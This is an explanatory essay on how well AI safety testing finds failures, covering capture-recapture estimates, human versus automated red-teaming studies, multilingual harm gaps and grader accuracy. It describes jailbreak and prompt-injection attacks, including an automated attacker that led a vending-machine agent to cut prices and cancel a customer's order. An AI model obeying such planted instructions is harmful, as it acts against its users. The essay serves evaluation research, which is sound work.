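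Testers can know the full list of failures if they plant the failures themselves, as GDS and Equal Entry did with their test sites. Software engineers have also used planted faults to estimate how many real ones a program contains. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces the idea to a 1972 proposal by Mills. Suppose a team plants 20 faults, and its testers find 15 of them along with 30 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers have found about three-quarters of the real faults too, so the program started with about 40 and about 10 remain.

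Planted faults tend to be easier to find than real ones, an objection that Briand and colleagues attribute to Musa. If the testers in the example had found only half of the real faults, 30 would remain. The same objection applies when AI researchers train a known bad behaviour into a model to score auditors on finding it.

The alternative is to treat experts' existing findings as the truth, as Mishra and colleagues did with the library audits. Those findings leave out whatever the experts don't notice or don't care about, and a recent test on computer code shows how much that can be. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took 20 open-source projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then had AI agents built on ten models search the old code.

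The best run found 20.8% of the maintainers' bugs, and no more than 8.1% of any run's reports matched one. Most of the unmatched reports were real bugs that the maintainers had not fixed, rather than false alarms. A panel of AI judges examined a sample of them and confirmed 84% as real. A human grader who checked some of the findings without seeing the verdicts agreed with the panel 93% of the time, leaving aside inconclusive cases.

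The agents and the maintainers also found different kinds of bugs. Wrong arithmetic, wrong comparisons and similar local errors made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs made up 8% of the agents' findings and 18% of the maintainers' fixes. The 20.8% is therefore a poor measure of what share of a program's bugs an agent can find, though it may be what a busy maintainer wants to know. Paina and colleagues estimate that at the current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs that agents reported would stay unfixed for at least ten years.

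Even against the same list, one model's recall ranged from 5.3% to 17.3%, depending on how much reasoning effort the researchers had it use. The list also contained mistakes, and the researchers rejected 12 of the 100 entries they checked by hand.

### Estimating what nobody found

Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population without catching every animal. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many carry marks. If most do, the first catch must have included most of the population. The method came to software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Two or more people search the same document independently, and a fault that more than one of them finds counts as recaptured.

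Suppose a tool finds 40 failures in an AI system and an expert finds 50, with 20 on both lists:

| | Expert found it | Expert missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool found it | 20 | 20 |
| Tool missed it | 30 | ? |

The expert found 20 of the tool's 40 failures, or half. If the tool's 40 are a fair sample of all the failures, then the expert found about half of those too. The expert found 50, so the total should be about 100:

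40 × 50 / 20 = 100

The tool and the expert found 70 different failures between them, which leaves an estimated 30 that neither found. The tool's estimated recall is 40% and the expert's is 50%. For two searchers, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, prefer Chapman's version, which corrects for small samples. It adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which here gives 41 × 51 / 21 − 1, or about 98.6 failures in total.

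The formula requires the two searches to be independent, so that a failure the tool has found is no more likely than any other to be on the expert's list. In practice, an obvious failure is obvious to both, and some failures escape both. Suppose the system has 60 more failures that neither the tool nor the expert could have found, perhaps because neither thought to ask about home-made diets. The three known numbers in the table stay the same, so the formula still gives 100:

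| | Estimate | Truth with 60 failures hidden from both |
|---|---|---|
| Total failures | 100 | 160 |
| Found by neither | 30 | 90 |
| Tool's recall | 40% | 25% |
| Recall of tool and expert together | 70% | 44% |

Shared blind spots therefore make the total look too small and recall look too high, and nothing in the counts reveals it.

This has happened in software inspections. Briand and colleagues tried several versions of the method on requirements documents that NASA professionals had inspected, and compared each estimate with the known number of defects. The estimates were usually too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version was accurate enough. With at least four, the versions that allow some defects to be harder to find than others did best, with a median error between 5% and 16%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software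 Inspections*, also report underestimates, which they attribute to software development not fully meeting the method's assumptions.

El-Emam and Laitenberger are more positive about using only two inspectors, but they tested the method for a less demanding purpose, deciding whether to inspect a document again. In their simulations, Chapman's version led to better decisions than the common practice of never reinspecting. An estimate can be good enough for that decision but too rough to support a recall figure.

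The error can be large. In 1998, Lawrence and Giles estimated the size of the web from the overlap between six search engines, and warned that their figure was a lower bound because the engines had similar coverage. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) reports that a later reanalysis, which allowed for some pages being easier to find than others, gave an estimate about 2.5 times as high.

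In another example, Pool (2023), in *Accessibility Metatesting*, ran nine accessibility scanners on 121 pages. The scanner alfa reported 5,605 issues and Continuum reported 3,089, with 953 in common by Pool's figures. The formula gives an estimated total of 5,605 × 3,089 / 953, or about 18,200, but a third scanner, QualWeb, reported 23,715 issues by itself. False alarms may explain some of the discrepancy, since Pool took the scanners' reports at face value. Pool also assumed the greatest possible overlap between tools, which lowers the estimate. Still, a team with only the first two scanners would have had no reason to doubt the estimate.

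The simplest way to get two searches of an AI system would be to run the same auditing agent twice, but the two runs would tend to miss the same things. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a study of language models reviewing work for errors, separate sessions of one model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while sessions of different models shared 37% to 46%. Using a different model for the second search is therefore better, though the two searches would still not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

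Pairing a tool with a human expert reduces this problem but can create the opposite one. If a scanner mostly finds contrast failures and an expert mostly finds keyboard failures, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will greatly overestimate the total. With 5 shared failures instead of 20, the estimate in the example rises from 100 to 400. A separate estimate for each type of failure that both can find is safer, and *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) suggests this approach for agents that specialise.

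Chang and Zhang also work out how much can be known about recall without assuming independence. In their example, three AI reviewers pick 200 of 1,000 papers submitted to a conference, and human experts accept 120 of the 200. Nobody has read the other 800, which could all be good or all be bad, so the reviewers' recall lies anywhere between 13% (120 of 920) and 100%. The experts check which reviewer picked which of the 120 papers and find little overlap. If a paper picked by one reviewer is at least as likely as others to be picked by another, the small overlap implies that the three missed at least 150 good papers. Recall is then at most 44%, but it could be as low as 13%, because any number of the 800 unread papers may be good ones that none of the reviewers would ever pick.

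To narrow that range without making assumptions about the reviewers, experts would have to read a random sample of the rejected papers. Reading 192 of the 800 is enough to estimate the number of missed papers to within 50, with 95% confidence. If the estimate were 150 missed papers, recall would be between about 38% and 55%.

An AI developer could do the same with a fixed set of logged conversations by having experts read a random sample of those the automated check had passed. That would produce a recall figure for those conversations, as long as the experts could agree on what counted as a failure. The figure would not cover questions that nobody in the logs had asked.

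## Do automated attackers find more weaknesses than human red teams?

Because there is no full list of a model's failures, researchers who compare human and automated attackers usually choose in advance which failures to test. For example, they might ask both to make a model leak a password, then count how often each succeeds. This gives an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which an attack produced the chosen failure. The rate mainly measures how good an attacker is at triggering the chosen failures. It isn't recall, because it leaves out failures that nobody chose.

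Four such comparisons came out between 2024 and 2026. People did better in two of them, and automation did better in the other two.

### The four comparisons

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) is a study of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. Most of the team worked at Scale AI, a company that tests models for their developers. Experienced red teamers chatted over many turns with Llama 3 8B, a small open model protected by one of four defences, to try to make it comply with 240 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. Up to three people tried each request, and each person had at most 30 minutes.

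The team also ran six automated attacks against three of the defences, and each attack had to succeed with a single message. At least one attack worked on only 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3% of the requests, while people succeeded on 51.7%, 75.4% and 87.9%. The fourth defence, Cygnet, had a reported automated attack success rate of 0% in its developers' own tests, but people succeeded on 70.4% of the requests. Cygnet therefore looked safer than the other three on the automated results, although people broke it more often than one of them.

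Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the human and automated attacks, because only the people could hold a conversation with the model. Two of the automated attacks had an advantage too, since they could read the model's internal workings. The team left out Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, because its code was not yet available. The study is good evidence that single-message tests miss a lot, but it doesn't show whether people or programs are better at the same kind of attack.

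Crucible is a public website where people practise attacking language models, often by extracting a secret that the model has been told to protect. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges there. Users who automated some or all of their attempts eventually solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for users who worked only by hand.

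"Automated" here means that a person wrote or ran a program to send the attempts. In more than half of the automated cases, the same person also worked on the challenge by hand. The comparison is therefore between people who used scripts and people who didn't, and users chose their own group. Those who wrote a script were probably more skilled or more determined.

Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual sessions averaged 8. Part of that difference comes from how Mulla and colleagues sorted the sessions, since their first rule labelled any session with 10 or fewer requests as manual. A person who sent three messages and gave up would therefore count as a manual failure. Automated sessions had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the mix of challenges can't explain the whole gap in success rates, though the difference in effort might.

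People again did better than automated attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent acts against its user. The researchers held a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They also built an automated search in which a language model repeatedly revised its attacks based on the results, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

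The search was roughly as good as a strong individual participant in the competition, but worse than the participants as a group. Of the 29 scenarios that the search and the competition had in common, the search broke 20 (69%), while each was broken by at least one participant. However, this compares one run of the search with up to several hundred people. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search.

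In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an automated attacker trained by self-play. The training rewarded GPT-Red for each successful attack, and rewarded the defending models for resisting attacks and finishing their original tasks. It used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent production models.

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI made an internal copy of a public prompt injection contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people, according to the company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Each scenario had a fixed goal and a fixed place to plant the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original contest, which the security company Gray Swan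 ran in late 2025. In that contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000.

The 13% matches neither measure of success from the original contest. Dziemian and colleagues found that between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, and that for every model, people found at least one successful attack in 35% or more of its scenarios. In *GPT-Red*, the paper behind the announcement, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe the human result as an average attack success rate, so the 13% probably doesn't mean that the crowd failed completely in 87% of the scenarios. If it is an average over individual attacks, comparing 84% with 13% overstates GPT-Red's lead over the crowd as a whole. GPT-Red might still be well ahead, since 84% is far above 35%, but 35% is only a lower limit.

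| Comparison | Automated attacker | What the rate counts | People | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Six single-message attacks, combined | Harmful requests broken, out of 240, for three defences | 52% to 88% | 8% to 68% |
| Mulla and colleagues | Users' own programs | Challenges each user solved | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| Nasr and colleagues | A search with up to 800 queries | Scenarios broken at least once, out of 29 | 100% | 69% |
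| Wallace and colleagues | GPT-Red | Scenarios, by OpenAI's description | 13% | 84% |

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how strong the automated attacker is. Nasr and colleagues also tried a fixed attack template that comes with their benchmark. It never worked on GPT-5 Mini, but their search succeeded 75% of the time. A developer who used only the template would have concluded that the model was secure.

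The GPT-Red experiment shows the same thing, with the same human result used in every comparison. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5 roughly matched people when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did better when it could try attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red did better still, beating people by a wide margin.

Automated attackers have also improved quickly. Before GPT-Red, OpenAI observed that automated red teamers often repeated known strategies or invented new ones that didn't work. After training an earlier attacker for its Atlas browser, OpenAI expected such attackers to get stronger as their underlying models improved. Human red teamers are unlikely to improve as fast, so their wins in 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence of how they would compare with the best automated attackers now.

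The number of turns matters too. The people in the Scale AI study could spread an attack over a conversation, but the programs could not. In the contest that OpenAI copied, everyone had to plant a single piece of text for the agent to act on. GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that take several turns, so its 84% may not carry over to long conversations, where people did well in 2024.

Differences in effort can favour either side. On Crucible, the programs made far more attempts than the people. In the 2025 competition, the crowd had the advantage. Suppose that 100 people attack a scenario, and each has an independent 5% chance of breaking it. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

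1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

A large group of fairly weak attackers can therefore get a nearly perfect combined score. Nasr and colleagues think their search would probably also have done better with several independent runs, because its results varied a lot between runs.

Counting scenarios instead of attempts can change a result even more. In the late 2025 contest, only 0.5% of the attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but people broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two figures were 8.5% and 100%. Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Claude when counting attempts, but about three times as vulnerable when counting scenarios. On Crucible, fewer than 2% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved almost half of the challenges they took on.

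Failed practice attempts also lower a success rate measured per attempt. Dziemian and colleagues counted every attempt a participant made, including those made while working out what to do. But GPT-Red can test many versions of an attack on its target and then submit only the best one.

### When can two attack success rates be compared?

According to *Comparison requires valid measurement*, comparing rates is meaningful if they estimate quantities worth comparing and are valid measurements of those quantities.

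A comparison of two jailbreak methods shows how the first condition can fail. A study credited one method with a success rate of 89% and its rival with 31%. But for the first method, the researchers had generated 392 responses to each harmful request and scored the most promising one. For the rival, they had generated a single response. Repetition alone makes a huge difference. An attack that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 independent tries with this probability:

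1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 98%

The paper likens this to comparing one medical treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. In a further experiment, sending each harmful request 50 times without a jailbreak produced at least one response that counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different grader. Much of the apparent success of clever attacks may therefore have come from repeated attempts.

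The second condition can fail when the test requests aren't clearly harmful. The 160 "harmful" requests in that earlier study included a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, only one clearly did, so a model that answers the other nine isn't necessarily unsafe.

The grader can also spoil a comparison, even if it is equally accurate on both sides. Suppose that half of the attacks on each of two systems really succeed, and that the grader is right 80% of the time on both. On system A, it recognises 76% of the real successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failed attacks as successes. On system B, the figures are 90% and 30%. The measured rates are:

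System A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%

System B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60%

System B looks less safe, but the whole difference comes from the grader. Grading can also create a false difference between human and automated attacks on the same system. Some automated attacks contain strings of nonsense that can make a model give confused answers, which graders mistake for successes. Nasr and colleagues guarded against this by checking all their attacks by hand, and Scale AI's team had people review the successes of both human and automated attacks.

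None of the four comparisons between people and automation clearly meets the first condition. The comparison between the 2025 search and the three people who tried all 29 scenarios comes closest, but those people put more effort into some scenarios than others. Nasr and colleagues say a fixed number of attempts per scenario would have given a more reliable result.

Comparing equal numbers of attempts may not be fair either. A program can make hundreds of attempts in the time a person takes to think of a few good ones, so giving both the same number of attempts favours people, while giving both the same number of hours favours programs. An equal budget might favour either, depending on wages and the price of computing. A developer deciding whom to hire or what to run probably cares most about cost.

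Comparability matters less to a developer who only wants to find weaknesses and fix them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* treats this as a separate use of red teaming, in which a single successful attack is valuable because it proves that a weakness exists. In 2025, the crowd broke nine scenarios that the automated search had failed to break, and these results are useful to a developer regardless of the crowd's size.

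### What GPT-Red's win establishes

GPT-Red's result is strong evidence that a trained attacker can be better than most people at searching for a way to reach a stated goal. Its success in unfamiliar scenarios suggests that it has learned more than tricks for its training tasks. OpenAI also had it attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals on the live system: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

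In each of these tests, though, someone had already decided what would count as a failure. GPT-Red did not have to identify a fourth way that the vending machine could be dangerous, for example, so its results are no evidence about harms outside the stated goals. Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that GPT-Red is not universally better than human red teamers, and that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it would not consider. They also report that it has had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks that use images.

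The humans in the comparison were participants in a public contest, not a professional red team, and their skill varied widely. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across several scenarios and models with little change, and four of the five each came from a single participant. GPT-Red may well beat these participants too, but a comparison with the average over all participants doesn't show that.

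GPT-Red has also weakened the objection that automated attackers only reuse ideas people have already had. An early version found what OpenAI calls a novel class of prompt injection, which succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. The 2025 search had given the objection some support, since Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among its attacks.

It's less clear that people would have missed the attack. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers discovered it at about the same time. In the late 2025 contest, participants used a strategy with the same name in nearly 14,000 attempts, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies listed in the analysis. The discovery is still good evidence that an automated attacker can come up with a powerful idea without copying it from people.

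OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6. The new class of attack now works less than 10% of the time. In the copied contest, GPT-Red's success rate fell below 4%, and none of the human attacks collected in 2025 still worked. Yet GPT-5.6 did less well on some of the attacks and settings that OpenAI had deliberately kept out of its training. Its success at resisting them ranged from a little over 50% to 89%. (How much reassurance a failed attack gives is a separate question.)

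Those results are a good reason to keep testing with attackers who played no part in the training. OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party red teams alongside GPT-Red. The public contest ran five more times between January and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Reflection and other leading developers are also sponsoring a three-week public bounty for prompt injections that work against production agents.

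## Which harms do automated tests miss because nobody listed them?

GPT-Red pursues goals people give it, and a benchmark covers only the harms its developers wrote down. Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that this limits what automated testing can find, however good the attackers become.

The argument is that the people who build a benchmark choose harms, attacks and settings that reflect their own surroundings, which today mostly means the English language, American and British law, and Western institutions. The resulting test rarely turns up harms they didn't list. An automated attacker can't solve this by searching harder, because noticing a missing harm usually takes familiarity with a place where it happens. Gaikwad calls the difference between the population a test was written for and the one that uses the system the "threat-model coverage gap".

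### Searching a list and extending it

Contests between people and programs mix two abilities that Gaikwad thinks testers should measure separately. One is searching a given list of harms, which automation does well. The other is extending the list, which Gaikwad would measure by how fast testers identify categories of harm that nobody had catalogued.

Suppose a chatbot can cause 100 kinds of harm and its developers have listed 60. An attacker that can trigger half of the listed harms finds 30. A perfect attacker finds all 60 and scores 100%, but the chatbot can still cause the other 40, which the score doesn't measure.

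A test can also include a category of harm but miss a specific case within it. Almost any list of harms includes "dangerous health advice," but a test for it may still have no question about replacing chloride.

Broad categories may already cover most of what goes wrong. For *Safety Nudges* (2026), three people checked 100 real chatbot conversations against a list of problem types. They marked 111 issues between them, and only 4 went under "other". This is decent evidence that the list covers most familiar problems. It's weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones, since an annotator who doesn't recognise a harm won't mark it.

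### Bank cards and oxygen meters

Gaikwad draws on two older fields where careful testing missed something important. Academic cryptographers used to judge a system by the security of its mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that thieves had hardly ever broken the mathematics. By Gaikwad's account, almost all the fraud came from implementation and deployment mistakes and from human procedures that criminals exploited. The cryptographers' proofs were correct but didn't cover those attacks.

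Pulse oximeters estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. Manufacturers had calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. In a 2020 study that Gaikwad cites, the meters showed dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Repeating the calibration on more light-skinned people would not have exposed the error.

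Both cases show that a sound test can miss failures outside its scope, but they are weaker evidence that outsiders have to find those failures. Gaikwad says that later attacks on cryptography, such as recovering a secret key from how long a device takes to do a calculation, came from outside the original community. But the papers Gaikwad cites for these attacks appeared at the cryptographers' own conferences, so the researchers who wrote them can't have been very far outside. Researchers had documented the oximeter effect by 2005, and by then the main problem was that nobody had acted on the finding.

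### The same requests in six languages

To see whether a current model has such a gap, Gaikwad took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English benchmark, and used a translation model to put them into five other languages. The target was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and another model graded each answer as safe or unsafe. Gaikwad left 25 copyright requests out of the results because they measured ability instead of safety. (The model would reproduce English song lyrics, but it couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones.) The other 75 requests produced these numbers of unsafe answers:

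| Language | 50 standard requests | 25 "contextual" requests | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |

In the five other languages combined, the model gave unsafe answers to 35 of 375 requests, or 9.3%. Gaikwad calculates that a gap this large would appear about once in 770 experiments if the model were equally unsafe in English and the other languages. However, that calculation treats the 375 requests as independent, when they are the same 75 requests translated into five languages. A few requests that draw unsafe answers in several languages could account for many of the 35.

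The sample for each language is also small. Yoruba's 6 unsafe answers out of 25 are compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 43%, and no Yoruba speaker checked them. Translation can change what a request means, and the grader may have made mistakes. Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof and says it can't separate these causes from a real weakness in the model's safety training.

Native speakers got a different result for Yoruba with the same model. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and two speakers of each language scored the answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 34% of the English prompts and 11% of the Yoruba ones. It understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts, and often repeated the prompt or answered incoherently. In Pidgin, which is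 closer to English, it understood half of the prompts and gave harmful answers to 46%.

A model may be most dangerous in a language that it understands fairly well but has had little safety training in, and a language's distance from English doesn't by itself determine how safe the model is. The gap in safety between languages also varies by model. GPT-4o Mini gave harmful answers 18% of the time in English and 41% of the time in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash understood English, Yoruba and Pidgin and was about equally safe in all three.

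Gaikwad's experiment is also better evidence that the gap exists than that automation can't close it. It added languages but no new harms. Once Gaikwad had decided to include Yoruba, programs did the rest in about two hours on a laptop. A developer could add fifty more languages the same way if the translation and grading were good enough.

### What people from other places add

A group of 155 experts from six African countries, including health workers, teachers, religious leaders and lawyers, wrote 8,091 questions for a Google project. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark Gaikwad also cites, used some of the English questions as starting points. One concerned a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks. A benchmark developer in California would probably not think of that, though it fits under "misinformation", one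 of the project's existing themes.

AI models then turned each question into a set of rules and wrote conversations that followed or broke them, and Google Translate translated both into African languages. Abdullahi and colleagues tested how well 15 models, some specialised safety filters and others general-purpose, could spot the violations. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. Fourteen of the 15 scored lower when both the rules and the conversations were in African languages instead of English. DeepSeek-3.1, which scored highest in the African languages, fell from 98 in English to 81.

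This supports Gaikwad's point that English results overstate safety elsewhere, although translation errors may explain part of the drop. It is weaker evidence about harms missing from the tests, because all seven general-purpose models scored above 94 in English on conversations about African situations. The models seem to have handled the local content well once somebody had written a rule for it.

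Anyanwu and colleagues give a rough idea of how many new prompts people have to write to cover missing harms. They adapted 172 of their 400 prompts from four existing collections, but wrote the other 228 (57%) themselves because the collections didn't adequately cover harms specific to Nigeria, such as political rumours on Nigerian social media and stereotypes about the country's ethnic groups.

The clearest cases of people adding harms to a list come from image generators. In *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), students in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states submitted about 26,000 images they considered harmful. The form offered the usual types of harm, plus an "Other" option with space to explain. In Ghana, students objected to images of a man waving with his left hand, which people there frown upon, and of Ga fishermen fishing on a Tuesday, which is taboo. During a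 workshop, some Nigerian participants objected to a picture of a cat's eye because cats are associated with witchcraft.

It's debatable whether a left-handed wave is a safety failure. Rastogi and colleagues don't settle how a model should respond in such cases, so extending a list of harms involves deciding what belongs on it as well as noticing what is missing. They also used a language model to group the students' comments, and acknowledge that it may have missed whole non-Western themes.

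Background seems to matter more for recognising some harms than for triggering them. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people try to make a chatbot produce hate speech, stereotypes and other violations of a safety policy. Half of the attacks targeting a particular race or gender came from members of that group, and these were no more successful than other people's attacks. But when members of the group judged the conversations, they found violations in 45%, compared with 39% for other judges. (The paper's table gives 39%, but its text gives 30%.) Gaikwad cites the study as evidence that evaluators catch the failures their background prepares them to expect, but only the judging results support this.

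Weidinger and colleagues also compared three collections of red-team conversations with conversations that ordinary users had flagged for undesired behaviour. About 30% of the flagged conversations fell into a group about advice and recommendations, but fewer than 1% of the red-team conversations did. Some of the flagged behaviour was probably harmless, and the red teamers had other assignments. Still, a request for a salt substitute is an ordinary request for advice, which the red-team conversations rarely included.

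### Can incident reports extend the list?

Developers can add a harm to the list after it has hurt someone. Gaikwad accepts that this works to some extent. In 2023, researchers had broken GPT-4 79% of the time by translating requests into less common languages, and the much lower rates in the new experiment are consistent with developers having learned from such findings. (The model and the test were different, so this is only suggestive.)

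*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that developers and researchers list with 869 incidents in a public database. Malicious use, which includes scams and deepfakes, made up 22% of the incidents, 17% of the risks researchers listed and only 4% of those developers listed. Incident reports can therefore show developers which harms they are neglecting. But the comparison couldn't reveal a new category of harm, because Rao and colleagues sorted all three sources into the same seven existing categories.

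Gaikwad mainly objects that some harms are more likely to be reported than others. Incident databases rely mostly on English-language news, so they underrepresent harms to people whom that news rarely covers. The bromide poisoning became known because the patient reached a hospital whose doctors asked about his diet and published the case. Someone poisoned the same way in a village without a clinic would probably not appear in any database, however quickly it was updated.

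### Can AI models extend it?

Models can already propose new harms to test for. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent reads published research on agent safety and maintains lists of risks, attack methods and settings. The resulting benchmark covers 124 categories of risk. The agent adds a new category only if at least five papers or attack scenarios support it. This sensibly filters out noise, but it also excludes any harm that few people have written about.

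*LITMUS* (2026) describes a system that takes risks from an existing list and searches the scientific literature for evidence that a given use of AI carries them. It worked for well-documented categories of risk but struggled with sparsely documented ones.

Other tools make the search more varied. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) gave an automated attacker invented identities and raised its success rate by up to 144% over an earlier method. In a follow-up, *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a stay-at-home mother persona led to prompts with words like "homemade", unlike those from expert personas. These experiments measured how often attacks succeeded and how varied they were, but not whether the personas led to new categories of harm. The tool in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) finds many different examples of a failure, but a person has to describe the failure first.

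Models may still be able to extend a list. Gaikwad's third step is nearly true by definition for a program allowed to search only the list it was given, but it's much less obviously true for a model asked, "What does this list leave out for people in northern Nigeria?" A current model has been trained on a lot of text about Nigeria and would probably suggest something useful, though it might do worse on customs and slang that people rarely write down.

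### What would refute the argument

Gaikwad names three results that would count against the argument:

- An automated attacker, restricted to an English-centred list, finds harms specific to non-Western settings as often as evaluators from those settings do.
- The harms that English benchmarks miss turn out to be spread randomly across languages and countries.
- Incident reporting shows no bias by language or access, and developers deal with non-English harms as quickly as English ones.

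Gaikwad's experiment was an initial test of the second, and it did not refute the argument. The first matters most for deciding whether to replace people, but restricting the attacker to the old list makes the argument too hard to refute. A fairer test would have a model and a group of local evaluators each propose additions, then have other local people judge the proposals without knowing who made them. If the model's proposals were as good and included most of what the evaluators proposed, developers would have much less reason to rely on local evaluators for new ideas.

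### Experts who share a background

Human experts don't automatically think of unlisted harms either. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners who create or use red-teaming datasets. The practitioners' disciplines shaped whether they treated red teaming as exploration or as classification. The paper concludes that their idea of risk led them to overlook who uses a system and in what context. Hiring more people with the same training would produce more attacks, but probably on much the same harms.

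Even the students in Ghana, Nigeria and India were younger, better educated and probably more exposed to Western media than most people around them. A farmer or a grandmother in the same region might have objected to different pictures.

Benchmarks, expert ratings and red teaming all rarely measure how much more harm a person can do with a model than with ordinary tools such as a search engine, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026). Red teamers usually stop once the model has produced something harmful, so they may record the same failure whether the answer repeats what anyone could look up or lets a novice do something they couldn't do before.

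## Does an automated grader recognise a failure when it sees one?

Even when a test triggers a failure, the grader may mark it as fine. Researchers measure how often this happens by having people regrade work that a program has already graded. Some of the best evidence comes from programming, where the grader is usually a set of tests and people can say fairly definitely whether they would use the code.

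### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a bug report or feature request, along with the project's code from before developers addressed it, and has to write the fix or feature. The grader then runs tests the model hasn't seen. Some check that the fix or feature works, and others check that the rest of the code still works. The model gets credit only if all the tests pass.

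In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of whether these changes would be accepted into the projects. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the tests, but the maintainers would have merged only about half of those, even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were.

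To adjust the scores, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. A model whose code was exactly as good as the human developers' would therefore have scored about 68%, so METR treated 68% as full marks. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score was 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the tests scored the models 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers did, on average. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points.

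The 68% is based on only 47 human changes, so it could easily be ten points too high or too low, and METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. But this uncertainty can't explain the whole gap, which by a rough calculation from METR's counts would be about 18 points if the true figure were 55% and about 30 points if it were 81%.

METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change, which limits the effect of any prejudice against AI code. But maintainers may have recognised changes that their own projects had merged. If so, they probably accepted more of the human changes than they otherwise would have, which would make the adjusted gap too large.

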